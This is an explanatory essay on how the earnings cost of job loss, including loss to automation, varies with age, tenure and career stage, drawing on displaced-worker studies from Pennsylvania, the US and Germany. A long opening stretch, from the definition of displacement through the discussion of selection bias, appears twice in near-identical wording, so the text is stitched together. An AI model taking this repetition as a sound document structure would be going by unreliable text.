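# Age, career stage and the cost of losing work to automation

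## What displacement is and how its cost is measured

Job displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because the employer closed, cut staff or abolished the position, regardless of the worker's conduct. It includes the loss of a job whose tasks a machine has taken over. Economists who follow displaced workers for years find that, on average, their earnings fall a long way and stay low. That average combines workers at very different career stages, so it doesn't show how much the effect of losing the same job differs between a 28-year-old and a 52-year-old.

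The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The definition excludes people who quit for other reasons or were fired for misconduct. According to the household survey behind the summary, about 7.4 million Americans were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025.

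### Age, tenure and the years left to work

The 28-year-old and the 52-year-old probably also differ in career stage and tenure. Career stage means how far a worker is through working life: early career (under 30), the thirties, older mid-career (about 40 to 54) and near retirement (55 and over). Tenure means the years a worker has spent with the current employer, and it rises with age. In January 2018, median tenure was 2.8 years among Americans aged 25 to 34, 7.6 years at ages 45 to 54 and 10.1 years at 55 to 64, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Median tenure with current employer was 4.2 years in January 2018* (2018). But some older workers have short tenure. In January 2024, 10 percent of workers aged 55 to 64 had been with their employer for a year or less, according to the bureau's *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024* (2024).

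The distinction between age and tenure matters because the usual explanations of why displacement hurts workers are mostly about tenure. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) lists several. Long-serving workers may have specific skills, which are worth more in one firm, occupation or industry than elsewhere. They may have searched until they found an employer who suited them unusually well, or hold a job that pays above the market rate, perhaps because of a union. Or they may have accepted low pay early on in return for higher pay later, which they lose if they are laid off. An older worker who was hired recently has little of this to lose.

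The total loss also depends on how many years a worker has left before retirement. Suppose the 28-year-old and the 52-year-old each lose $6,000 a year until they turn 65. Discounted at 4 percent a year, the younger worker's 37 years of losses are worth about $115,000 today, and the older worker's 13 years about $60,000. Older workers, however, are less likely to find work again. Among people displaced in 2023–25 after at least three years in the job, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were back in work by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over. Some of the older people will have retired by choice, but the survey figures alone don't show how many.

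### How researchers estimate the loss

Researchers who study displacement measure an earnings loss as the gap between what displaced workers earn and what similar workers who kept their jobs earn. They use the second group's earnings to estimate what the displaced workers would have earned had they stayed, which nobody can observe. Most of the method is meant to make that estimate credible.

The study that set the pattern, by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, used Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records. Employers report wages to the state for tax purposes, so the records give accurate quarterly earnings, here for a 5 percent sample of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. The records do not show why anyone left a job, so Jacobson and colleagues inferred displacement from changes in the firm's employment. They counted workers as displaced if they left between 1980 and 1986 and the firm's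 employment in the following year was at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. Firms had to have at least 50 employees. A few of these workers will have quit or been sacked, but most people who leave a firm that is shrinking this much have little choice.

Jacobson and colleagues also limited their sample to people who had worked for the same firm for at least six years by the start of 1980. This excludes people who often change jobs by choice and focuses on those with the most to lose. It also makes the sample unusual, since they estimated that such workers made up about 18 percent of all displacements nationally in 1980–86. Later researchers often require three years instead, but even that leaves out 4.1 million of the 7.4 million displaced workers in the latest American count. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), a study mainly of deaths after job loss,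 cites evidence from administrative records that losses rise with tenure but are still substantial and long-lasting for workers with less of it.

The comparison group consisted of workers who met the same tenure rule and stayed with one employer through 1986. A simple version of the calculation compares this group's annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, with those of workers who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981.

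| | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed through 1986 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |
| Change | −$2,108 | +$3,095 | $5,203 |

Displaced workers already earned $2,804 less than the stayers in the 1970s, so losing their jobs cannot have caused that part of the gap. By 1986 the gap in annual earnings had grown by about $5,200, and economists call that increase a difference-in-differences estimate of what displacement cost. Comparing only the displaced workers' own earnings before and after would have put the loss at $2,108, because that leaves out the raises they missed.

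The event-study equation does the same thing for every group of displaced workers at once, and traces the loss quarter by quarter:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + xᵢₜβ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in quarter t.
- αᵢ is a "fixed effect", a separate constant for each worker. It takes out every permanent difference between people, such as schooling or ability, whether or not the records contain it.
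- γₜ is a constant for each calendar quarter, which takes out booms, recessions and general wage growth.
- xᵢₜ holds the characteristics that change over time, here age and age squared, each allowed to work differently for men and women. β is the set of weights on them.
- Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if worker i left the firm exactly k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. A negative k means the separation is still to come. For stayers it is always 0.
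- δₖ is the answer the researchers want: the effect of displacement on earnings k quarters after the event. Σₖ adds up the terms for every k, from 20 quarters before separation onwards.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

The count of losses starts 20 quarters before separation because a failing firm often cuts overtime or sends people home for a few weeks long before it lets them go. In the Pennsylvania records, pay began to slip about three years before separation, and by the last quarter in the old job it was about $1,000 below its expected level. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992), in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, calculated that they would have found losses nearly 50 percent smaller if they had used only one year of earlier earnings.

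### What the Pennsylvania study found

The sample contained 6,435 displaced workers, about three-quarters of them men and about three-quarters from manufacturing. In the first year after separation they earned $9,676 less than expected, or 39.6 percent of their 1979 earnings. In the fifth year they were still $6,575 short, or 26.9 percent, and their earnings had shown little further recovery after the third year. Most had found steady work well before then, so the lasting loss came from lower pay rather than unemployment. The fifth-year loss also varied considerably with place and timing. It was 33.9 percent for people displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, in the depths of a recession, and 19.1 percent for people displaced in Philadelphia in 1985.

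Age mattered less. Workers born in the 1950s lost $10,663 in the first year and $6,927 in the fifth, while those born in the 1930s lost $9,209 and $6,672. As a share of 1979 earnings, the younger group's fifth-year loss was larger, 32.2 percent against 26.1 percent, mainly because its members had been earning less. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan concluded in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), the best-known version of the study, that losses "depend only slightly on their age and sex".

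That sentence is weaker evidence here than it seems. Everybody in the sample had at least six years with one firm, which is unusual for a 28-year-old. The researchers also left out anyone born before 1930, to avoid confusing displacement with early retirement, so nobody in the sample was over 56. The study therefore compares younger and older workers who all had long tenure. This helps separate the effect of age from that of tenure, but it doesn't cover the many young workers who have neither long service nor much seniority to lose.

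Later studies have also found that the average loss is large and persistent. *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2007) repeated the analysis for Pennsylvania men, using earnings records running to 1991, and put the long-run loss at about 20 percent, with no catching up even eight to eleven years after the layoff. *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2023) found large and persistent losses in German records too. Those losses were nearly twice as large in downturns, and the study attributed much of the lasting damage to workers moving to lower-paying employers.

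### Adding up the years

A path of annual losses is hard to compare between people, so researchers often boil it down to one number. The present-value loss is the sum of earnings losses over a stated number of years, discounted so that a dollar lost later counts for less, and given as a percentage of what the worker would have earned over the same years:

present-value loss = [Σₛ Lₛ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹] ÷ [Σₛ Eₛ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹]

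Lₛ is the loss in year s after displacement, Eₛ is what the worker would have earned that year, and r is the discount rate. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used a discount rate of 5 percent and a period of 20 years. For years 11 to 20, where many workers' records run out, they assumed that the loss shrinks at a constant rate. They studied American men aged 50 or under who had at least three years' tenure and lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. The average loss was 11.9 percent of expected earnings, or 1.71 years of previous pay.

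The two ways of putting it sound interchangeable, and for an average they nearly are. For comparing ages they are not. Men displaced between 21 and 30 lost 2.1 years of previous pay, more than the 1.8 years lost by men displaced between 51 and 60. As a percentage of expected earnings the order flips: 9.8 percent for the younger men and 24.0 percent for the older. (Men in their thirties lost least on both measures, which gives the figures a U shape.)

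Some arithmetic on Davis and von Wachter's figures explains the reversal. The younger men had been earning about $24,000 a year, in 2000 dollars, but could have expected to average about $39,000 over the next 20 years. Their loss is therefore large relative to their old salary but modest relative to their expected earnings. The older men had been earning about $55,000 and had no such growth ahead of them. Davis and von Wachter also followed the older men for only 10 years, since most would then be at or near retirement. Losses are heaviest in the first few years, so a shorter period includes the worst of them and little of the recovery, which raises the percentage lost. In dollars, the older men lost about twice as much as the younger men, $99,288 against $50,240, even over half the time. A claim that one age group "loses more" therefore means very little without the measure and the number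 of years.

### Who gets laid off, and compared with whom

Employers do not choose at random whom to let go. If they pick people whose earnings would have stagnated anyway, comparing them with stayers overstates the earnings lost to displacement, a problem known as selection bias. The fixed effect αᵢ removes permanent differences between workers but not differences in how their earnings would have changed without displacement.

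Studying mass layoffs is the main defence against selection bias, because a firm that closes a whole plant has little choice about whom to lay off. Seniority rules limited that choice further in 1980s Pennsylvania, as Sullivan and von Wachter point out. Jacobson and colleagues also gave each worker a separate earnings trend, in case employers were laying off people with slow wage growth, and the estimated losses were slightly larger. A more convincing check doesn't depend on whom the employer chose. It compares everyone at firms that had a mass layoff, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that did not, and scales the result by the share who left. Davis and von Wachter report that this gives very similar answers. I therefore don't expect selection to explain much of the average loss, though none of these checks was designed to show whether employers select differently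 among the young and the old.

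## What displacement is and how its cost is measured

Job displacement is the involuntary loss of a job because the employer closed, shrank or abolished the position, not because of the worker's conduct. Workers are displaced when a plant closes, for example, or when a machine takes over the tasks of a post and the employer abolishes it. Economists who follow displaced workers for years find that, on average, their earnings fall a long way and stay low. That average combines people at very different points in their working lives, so it doesn't show how much the loss differs between a 28-year-old and a 52-year-old who lose the same job at the same time.

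The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) defines displaced workers as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The definition excludes people who quit for other reasons or were dismissed for misconduct. Using a household survey, the summary reports that about 7.4 million Americans were displaced between January 2023 and December 2025.

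### Age, tenure and the years left to work

The 28-year-old and the 52-year-old probably differ in career stage and tenure as well as age. Career stage means how far a worker is through working life: early career (under 30), the thirties, older mid-career (about 40 to 54) and near retirement (55 and over). Tenure means the years a worker has spent with the current employer. Median tenure rises with age. In January 2018 it was 2.8 years among Americans aged 25 to 34, 7.6 years at ages 45 to 54 and 10.1 years at 55 to 64 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 4.2 years in January 2018*, 2018). But an older worker can have short tenure. In January 2024, 10 percent of workers aged 55 to 64 had been with their employer for a year or less (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Median tenure with current employer was 3.9 years in January 2024*, 2024).

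The distinction between age and tenure matters because the usual explanations of why displaced workers lose earnings are mostly about tenure, so they mostly don't apply to an older worker who joined the firm recently. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993), in *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers*, list several. Long-serving workers may have specific skills, which are worth more in one firm, occupation or industry than elsewhere. They may have searched until they found an employer who suited them unusually well, or hold a job that pays above the market rate, perhaps because of a union. Or they may have accepted low pay early on in return for higher pay later, which they lose if they are laid off.

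The number of years until retirement also limits how long a loss can last. Suppose both workers lose $6,000 a year until they turn 65. Discounted at 4 percent a year, the 28-year-old's 37 years of losses are worth about $115,000 today, nearly twice the $60,000 or so that the 52-year-old loses over 13 years. But older workers are less likely to find work at all. Among people displaced in 2023–25 after at least three years in the job, the Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 72.9 percent of those aged 25 to 54 were back in work by January 2026, compared with 57.3 percent of those aged 55 to 64 and 38.6 percent of those 65 and over. Some of the older people will have retired by choice, but re-employment rates alone cannot show how many.

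### How researchers estimate the loss

Studies of job displacement define an earnings loss as the gap between what displaced workers earn and what similar workers who kept their jobs earn. Researchers use the second group's earnings to estimate what the displaced workers would have earned had they stayed, which nobody can observe. Most of the method is meant to make that estimate believable.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan set the pattern for later studies, using Pennsylvania's unemployment insurance records for a 5 percent sample of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. Quarterly earnings in these records are accurate because employers report wages to the state for tax purposes. The records do not include the reason anyone left a job, so Jacobson and colleagues inferred displacement from changes in the firm's employment. They counted workers as displaced if they left between 1980 and 1986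 and the firm's employment in the following year was at least 30 percent below its late-1970s peak. They included only firms with at least 50 employees. A few of these workers will have quit, but most people who leave a firm shrinking that much have little choice.

They also required everyone in the sample to have worked for the same firm for at least six years by the start of 1980. This rule excludes people who often change jobs by choice and focuses on those with the most to lose. It also makes the sample unusual. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that such workers made up about 18 percent of all displacements nationally in 1980–86. Later researchers often require three years instead, which still excludes 4.1 million of the 7.4 million displaced workers in the latest American count. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, a study mainly of deaths after job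 loss, cite evidence from administrative records that losses rise with tenure but are still substantial and long-lasting for workers with less of it.

The comparison group consisted of workers who met the same tenure rule and stayed with one employer through 1986. A simple version of the calculation compares the annual earnings, in 1987 dollars, of workers who lost their jobs in the last quarter of 1981 with those of the comparison group.

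| | Displaced in late 1981 | Stayed through 1986 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 1974–79 | $21,868 | $24,672 | $2,804 |
| 1986 | $19,759 | $27,767 | $8,008 |
| Change | −$2,108 | +$3,095 | $5,203 |

The displaced workers already earned $2,804 less than the stayers in the 1970s, so losing the job cannot have caused that part of the gap. The loss from displacement is the growth in the gap by 1986, about $5,200 in annual earnings. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. Comparing only the displaced workers' own earnings before and after would have put the loss at $2,108, because it leaves out the raises they missed.

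The event-study equation does the same thing for every group of displaced workers at once, and traces the loss quarter by quarter:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + xᵢₜβ + Σₖ δₖDᵏᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in quarter t.
- αᵢ is a "fixed effect", a separate constant for each worker. It takes out every permanent difference between people, such as schooling or ability, whether or not the records contain it.
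- γₜ is a constant for each calendar quarter, which takes out booms, recessions and general wage growth.
- xᵢₜ holds the characteristics that change over time, here age and age squared, with separate effects for men and women. β is the set of weights on them.
- Dᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if worker i left the firm exactly k quarters before quarter t, and 0 otherwise. A negative k means the separation is still to come. For stayers it is always 0.
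- δₖ is the number the researchers are after: the effect of displacement on earnings k quarters after the event. Σₖ adds up the terms for every k, from 20 quarters before separation onwards.
- εᵢₜ is whatever the rest of the equation leaves unexplained.

The count starts 20 quarters before separation because a failing firm often cuts overtime or sends people home for a few weeks long before it lets them go. In the Pennsylvania records, pay began to fall about three years before separation, and by the last quarter in the old job it was some $1,000 below its expected level. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) calculated in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* that they would have found losses nearly 50 percent smaller if they had had only one year of earlier earnings.

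### What the Pennsylvania study found

The sample contained 6,435 displaced workers, about three-quarters of them men and about three-quarters from manufacturing. In the first year after separation they earned $9,676 less than expected, or 39.6 percent of their 1979 earnings. In the fifth year they still earned $6,575 less than expected, or 26.9 percent, and there was little sign of further recovery after the third year. Nearly all had found steady work well before then, so the lasting loss came mostly from lower pay rather than unemployment. The size of the loss varied considerably with place and timing. In the fifth year it was 33.9 percent for people displaced in Pittsburgh in 1982, during a deep recession, and 19.1 percent for people displaced in Philadelphia in 1985.

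Losses varied less with age. Workers born in the 1950s lost $10,663 in the first year and those born in the 1930s lost $9,209; in the fifth year the figures were $6,927 and $6,672. As a share of 1979 earnings, the younger group's fifth-year loss was larger, 32.2 percent against 26.1 percent, mainly because its 1979 earnings were lower. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), the best-known version of the study, concluded that workers' losses "depend only slightly on their age and sex".

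That conclusion is weaker than it seems. Everyone in the sample had spent at least six years with one firm, which is unusual for a 28-year-old. The researchers also excluded anyone born before 1930 to avoid confusing displacement with early retirement, so nobody was over 56 at separation. Comparing younger and older workers who all had long tenure helps separate the effect of age from that of tenure, but it doesn't show what happens to the many young workers who have been in their jobs for only a year or two.

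Later studies have also found that the average loss is large and persistent. In *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2007) repeated the analysis for Pennsylvania men with earnings records running to 1991. They put the long-run loss at about 20 percent and saw no catching up even eight to eleven years after the layoff. The pattern also holds beyond one American state in a bad decade. In *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources*, Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2023) found large and persistent losses in German records, nearly twice as large in downturns. They attributed much of the lasting loss to workers moving to lower-paying employers.

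### Adding up the years

A path of annual losses is hard to compare between people, so researchers often boil it down to one number. The present-value loss is the sum of earnings losses over a stated number of years, discounted so that a dollar lost later counts for less, and given as a percentage of what the worker would have earned over the same years:

present-value loss = [Σₛ Lₛ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹] ÷ [Σₛ Eₛ / (1 + r)ˢ⁻¹]

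Lₛ is the loss in year s after displacement, Eₛ is what the worker would have earned that year, and r is the discount rate. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used a discount rate of 5 percent and a period of 20 years. For years 11 to 20, where many workers' records run out, they assumed the loss shrinks at a constant rate. They studied American men aged 50 or under who had at least three years' tenure and lost their jobs in mass layoffs between 1980 and 2005. The average loss was 11.9 percent of expected earnings, or 1.71 years of previous pay.

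The two ways of putting it sound interchangeable. For comparing ages they are not. Men displaced between 21 and 30 lost 2.1 years of previous pay, more than the 1.8 years lost by men displaced between 51 and 60. As a percentage of expected earnings the order flips: 9.8 percent for the younger men and 24.0 percent for the older. (Men in their thirties lost least on both measures, which gives the figures a U shape.)

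Some arithmetic on Davis and von Wachter's figures explains the flip. The younger men had been earning about $24,000 a year, in 2000 dollars, but could have expected an average of about $39,000 over the next 20 years. Their loss is therefore larger relative to their old salary than to their expected earnings. The older men had been earning about $55,000 and could not expect similar growth. Davis and von Wachter also followed the older men for only 10 years. Losses are usually heaviest in the first few years, so a shorter window includes less of the recovery and raises the percentage lost. In dollars, the older men lost about twice as much even over half the time, $99,288 against $50,240. A claim that one age group "loses more" therefore means very little without the measure and the number of years.

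### Who gets laid off, and compared with whom

Employers do not choose at random whom to let go. If they pick people whose earnings were going to stagnate anyway, comparing them with stayers overstates the earnings lost to displacement, a form of selection bias. The fixed effect αᵢ removes permanent differences between workers but not differences in their earnings trends.

Studying mass layoffs is the main way to limit selection by employers, because a firm that closes a whole plant has little choice over whom to dismiss. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that seniority rules limited that choice further in 1980s Pennsylvania. Jacobson and colleagues also gave each worker a separate earnings trend, in case employers were dismissing people with slow wage growth, and estimated slightly larger losses. A more convincing check compares everyone at firms that had a mass layoff, including those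 who kept their jobs, with everyone at firms that did not, so the result doesn't depend on whom employers chose to dismiss. Davis and von Wachter report that this comparison gives very similar estimates. Selection therefore probably explains little of the average loss, but employers may choose differently among younger and older workers in ways the average doesn't show.

Another kind of selection has the opposite effect. About a quarter of the long-tenure workers in Pennsylvania who left their jobs never again showed earnings in the state's records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, and others had not worked again. Jacobson and colleagues excluded all of them. Including them with zero earnings would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points, and the true loss lies somewhere between the two estimates. The choice matters for comparisons by age because a sample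 restricted to people who went back to work leaves out older workers whose displacement led to early retirement.

The estimated loss also depends on the comparison group. When Jacobson and colleagues compared displaced workers only with workers who kept their jobs at the same firm, the loss shrank by about 20 percent, because the pay of those who stayed had suffered too. Subtracting their losses isolates the cost of losing the job, while leaving them in captures the whole cost of the firm's decline, so the right choice depends on the question. Comparing displaced workers with people in uninterrupted employment also sets a demanding standard, because many people who escape a mass layoff change jobs anyway. Davis and von Wachter find that adding workers who left in other circumstances to the comparison group cuts the estimates by about a quarter. They think the truth is closer to the higher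 figure, but the loss is large under both.

### Three views about age

Researchers agree much more about the average cost of displacement than about how it differs between, say, a 28-year-old and a 52-year-old. Some think older mid-career workers lose most, while others think the young lose as much or more. A third view is that age predicts little about who suffers once researchers account for other circumstances, such as tenure, industry and the local economy.

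## The case that older mid-career workers lose most

German men who lose their jobs in a mass layoff at 30 earn about 20 percent less five years later than they otherwise would have. For those laid off at 55, the loss is 41 percent. These estimates, from *Social Security and Life-Cycle Variation in the Cost of Job Loss* (Leenders and Wallenius, 2025), strongly support the view that displacement costs older workers most. The argument is that older workers' skills and pay depend more on their old employer, that they have fewer years left to benefit from retraining, and that other employers hesitate to hire people over 50.

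### How losses rise with age

Leenders and Wallenius used social security records for 2005 to 2017. They counted a man as displaced if he had worked for at least a year at a workplace with 50 or more employees, his employer's stated reason for the separation pointed to a layoff, and the workplace closed or lost at least 20 percent of its staff at the time. They estimated the loss separately for every age, comparing, for example, men who lost their jobs at 55 with men of the same age who did not.

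The same-age comparison matters because many workers in their late fifties will soon retire whatever happens. When Leenders and Wallenius left age out of the comparison, the five-year loss stopped rising at around 50. With age included, it kept rising until at least 58. The older men also recovered less. A year after losing their jobs, men displaced at 30 were 32 percent short and men displaced at 55 were 46 percent short, so by the fifth year the younger men had made up over a third of the initial loss and the older men about a tenth. (At many ages the recovery is too small to be statistically significant.)

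American records show the same pattern. *Age Differences in Job Displacement, Job Search, and Reemployment* (Johnson and Mommaerts, 2011) reports that Couch, Jolly and Placzek found first-year losses in Connecticut of 20 percent at age 40, 26 percent at 50 and 59 percent at 62. The increase between 40 and 50 is modest, and some of the loss at 62 is probably due to retirement.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, by contrast, found little difference by age in Pennsylvania, where everyone in their sample had at least six years' tenure. The German sample included men with as little as one year. Its older men had probably worked for their employers much longer on average than its younger men, so part of the rise with age may be due to tenure.

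### Why pay falls further

Older workers have had more time to build up skills specific to their employer or industry. A claims handler who has spent 20 years with one insurer knows its software, its products and whom to call about a difficult case. Another insurer will pay for some of that knowledge, but a hospital will pay for almost none of it. This explanation fits earlier studies reviewed by Johnson and Mommaerts, which found that losses tend to be larger among workers with long tenure and those who change industry.

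But older workers don't seem to change fields more often than younger ones. Johnson and Mommaerts found that about half of displaced Americans who returned to work entered a different broad occupation, and the share hardly varied with age among men over 25. If specific skills explain the larger loss at 52, each move must cost an older worker more.

Under seniority pay, workers are underpaid at first in return for being overpaid later. A 52-year-old who loses such a job has already worked through the underpaid years but misses the overpaid ones, and a new employer has no reason to make up the lost pay.

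Older workers take much larger pay cuts than younger ones when they find new jobs. Among re-employed men aged 50 to 61, Johnson and Mommaerts found that the median hourly wage in the new job was 20 percent below the median in the old one, compared with 2 percent at ages 25 to 34. Hours barely changed. *Age Disparities in Unemployment and Reemployment During the Great Recession and Recovery* (Johnson and Butrica 2012) reports a similar gap, with cuts of 21 percent at ages 51 to 61 and 7 percent at ages 25 to 34.

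These figures can't separate lost skills from lost seniority pay, because both appear as a lower wage in the new job. They also leave out the raises workers missed, and young workers usually get more raises. The true difference between the age groups is therefore probably smaller than the reported 20 percent versus 2 percent.

A worker can also lose pay by leaving a firm that pays more than others would for the same person. Economists estimate this pay premium by following people who move between firms. Schmieder and colleagues matched displaced West German men with similar men who had kept their jobs, and found that lost premiums explained most of the average fall in wages. Lost premiums also explained much of why losses nearly double in downturns, when the firms that are hiring tend to pay less. Changes of occupation or industry mattered too, but part of their apparent effect came from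 moves to lower-paying employers, so some of the loss that seems to come from lost skills may come from losing the premium.

Older workers may lose more because they have had longer to reach a well-paying employer, but the German finding about premiums describes the average displaced man and doesn't establish that older men lose more of the premium. Schmieder and colleagues also found that low-wage workers lost more of it than higher-wage workers leaving the same workplace, so the loss depends on more than how well paid someone was. The time older workers spend out of work is a better reason to expect them to lose more. In the German records, longer spells without a job went with lower wages afterwards, and moves to lower-paying employers accounted for almost half of that wage penalty.

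### Whether retraining can pay off

Older workers have fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining. Suppose a course costs $20,000 in fees and lost pay, and raises earnings by $3,000 a year until age 65. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the raise is worth about $57,000 today to a 28-year-old, $30,000 to a 52-year-old and $13,000 to a 60-year-old. The course pays for itself for anyone younger than about 57. If it costs $40,000, perhaps because it takes a year or two away from full-time work, the cut-off drops to about 45.

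On these invented figures, having too few working years left rules out a short course only for people near retirement, but it can make a complete career change a poor investment for someone in their late forties. That is a serious disadvantage when a machine has taken over their old occupation's tasks and a similar job is hard to find.

Employers make a similar calculation when they train new recruits, but they care about how long the recruit will stay. A 52-year-old who might stay for 13 years isn't obviously a worse prospect than a 28-year-old who might leave in three. If employers avoid older applicants because of training costs, they may be giving too much weight to the retirement date.

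### Finding work after 50

Johnson and Mommaerts studied 6,609 people who lost their jobs, using a US government survey that interviewed households every four months for up to four years between 1996 and 2007. Within six months, 70 percent of those aged 25 to 34 and 69 percent of those aged 35 to 49 were back in work, but only 58 percent of those aged 50 to 61 were. The difference persisted after Johnson and Mommaerts accounted for health, education, household wealth, previous pay and the type of job lost. In any given month, a displaced man aged 50 to 61 was 39 percent less likely to find work than one aged 25 to 34. For women the difference was 18 percent.

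This evidence supports the case only from about age 50, well into older mid-career, because the rates below 50 are nearly identical. A displaced American of 45 seems to find work about as quickly as one of 30. The disadvantage may start earlier in Germany. In the records that Leenders and Wallenius used, about 20 percent of jobless men aged 25 to 40 found work each quarter, compared with 12 percent of those aged 40 to 55.

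Johnson and Mommaerts interpret the slower return to work as a sign that some employers are reluctant to hire older people. Older applicants, who often have savings and are used to a good salary, may instead be holding out for a better offer. But people who hold out successfully should end up with smaller pay cuts, and the older workers had both longer searches and larger cuts. That makes employer reluctance more likely, though weaker demand for older applicants' skills would produce the same pattern. A household survey shows who found a job but not whom employers turned down. Researchers can test for age discrimination directly with a hiring experiment, in which they send employers applications that differ only in the applicant's age and count the replies.

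### Retirement or failed search

Some older workers who lose a job don't want another one, and counting them as people who failed to find work would exaggerate the harm. Chan and Stevens (2001), in *Job Loss and Employment Patterns of Older Workers*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing displaced Americans aged 50 and over with similar people who had not lost their jobs. Because a job found after displacement may not last, they estimated both the chance of returning to work and the chance of leaving the new job. Four years after a job loss at 55, the employment rate was still 20 percentage points below the comparison group's.

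People in the comparison group retire too, so ordinary retirement can't explain that gap. But displacement may have led some people to retire earlier than they had planned. Some of them will have been content to stop working, and others will have given up looking for a job.

Among long-tenured displaced workers in the United States, the re-employment rate in January 2026 was about 16 percentage points lower at ages 55 to 64 than at ages 25 to 54. Across all ages, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) counts 18.3 percent of these workers as unemployed, meaning available for work and looking for it, and 15.7 percent as outside the labour force. The previous release, *Worker Displacement* (2024), gives the full split by age for January 2024.

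| Age | Working | Unemployed | Outside the labour force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 74.5% | 16.7% | 8.8% |
| 55–64 | 55.3% | 16.1% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 34.4% | 13.1% | 52.5% |

Almost the same share of the two younger groups was unemployed, and the whole 19-point difference in employment between them came from people outside the labour force. If all of those people had freely chosen to stop working, it would be fairer to compare only those working or looking for work. The difference would then be much smaller, with 18 percent of the 25–54 group and 23 percent of the 55–64 group without a job.

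But not everyone who stops looking has chosen to retire. In March 2010 the John J. Heldrich Center for Workforce Development resurveyed Americans who had been unemployed the previous August. Johnson and Mommaerts report that only 14 percent of those aged 55 and over had jobs, compared with 37 percent of younger people. Another 21 percent of the older group were jobless and had stopped looking, mainly because they were discouraged. The survey came just after a deep recession, so that share is probably lower in normal times.

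Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share outside the labour force fell from 36.6 percent in January 2024 to 19.6 percent in January 2026. The survey covers few such men, so chance may explain some of the fall, but their wish to retire is unlikely to have weakened that much in two years.

Johnson and Mommaerts offer better evidence that failed job searches matter. They excluded people who had stopped looking for work from that point on, and still found that men in their fifties took much longer to find jobs than younger men. When they included those who had given up, the older workers' disadvantage was much larger.

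### How much pension and benefit rules explain

Germany pays unemployment benefits for up to 12 months to workers under 50, and the limit rises in steps to 24 months from age 58. It also lets people draw a reduced pension from age 63. If these rules caused most of the extra loss among older men, the German pattern would be weak evidence about countries with different rules.

Leenders and Wallenius built a model in which men look for jobs, save and decide when to retire under the German rules. They simulated each man's working life with and without a job loss and measured the difference in his remaining lifetime income, including benefits and pensions. Then they switched off one part of the model after another to see how much of the loss disappeared. The table groups their results, in percentage points of remaining lifetime income. A negative number means the factor made the loss smaller.

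| Source of the loss | Age 30 | Age 45 | Age 60 | Age 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment benefit rules | 1.0 | 0.8 | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| Pension rules | 0.0 | −0.3 | 3.1 | 12.4 |
| Chance of finding a job changing with age | −1.9 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 1.9 |
| Job search, skills and better-paying jobs | 7.0 | 9.4 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Mortality and other factors | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.9 | −0.2 |
| **Total loss** | **7.9** | **15.9** | **21.1** | **17.9** |

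(The column for age 30 doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

Pension rules are the main cause of the loss only at 62, when they account for more than two-thirds of it. The main reason is that a man in the model who has a job can work until 70, while one without a job must retire at 65, so a man who loses his job at 62 can lose several years of possible work. At 60, unemployment benefits, which last longer for older men and rise with their previous pay, more than offset the effect of the pension rules. At 45, pension and benefit rules together add only half a point to a loss of 15.9 points.

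Between 30 and 60, the falling chance of finding a job adds more to the loss than any other factor. The model takes that decline from the German records without explaining it, so the cause could be employer reluctance or anything else that slows an older man's search. The model also treats skills as equally useful everywhere, so it can't test whether older men lose more specific skills. It includes a ladder of better- and worse-paying jobs, but losing one's place on it adds 1.2 points to the loss at both 30 and 45. This is weak support for the idea that mid-career workers lose more because they have climbed higher.

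The exact shares are somewhat uncertain because they depend on the order in which Leenders and Wallenius switched off factors in the model, and because the model exaggerates some pay cuts. For men who found work within six months, it predicts that wages fall by about 13 percent, compared with 3 percent in the records. The finding that pension rules matter little before the late fifties is probably more reliable than any single number in the table.

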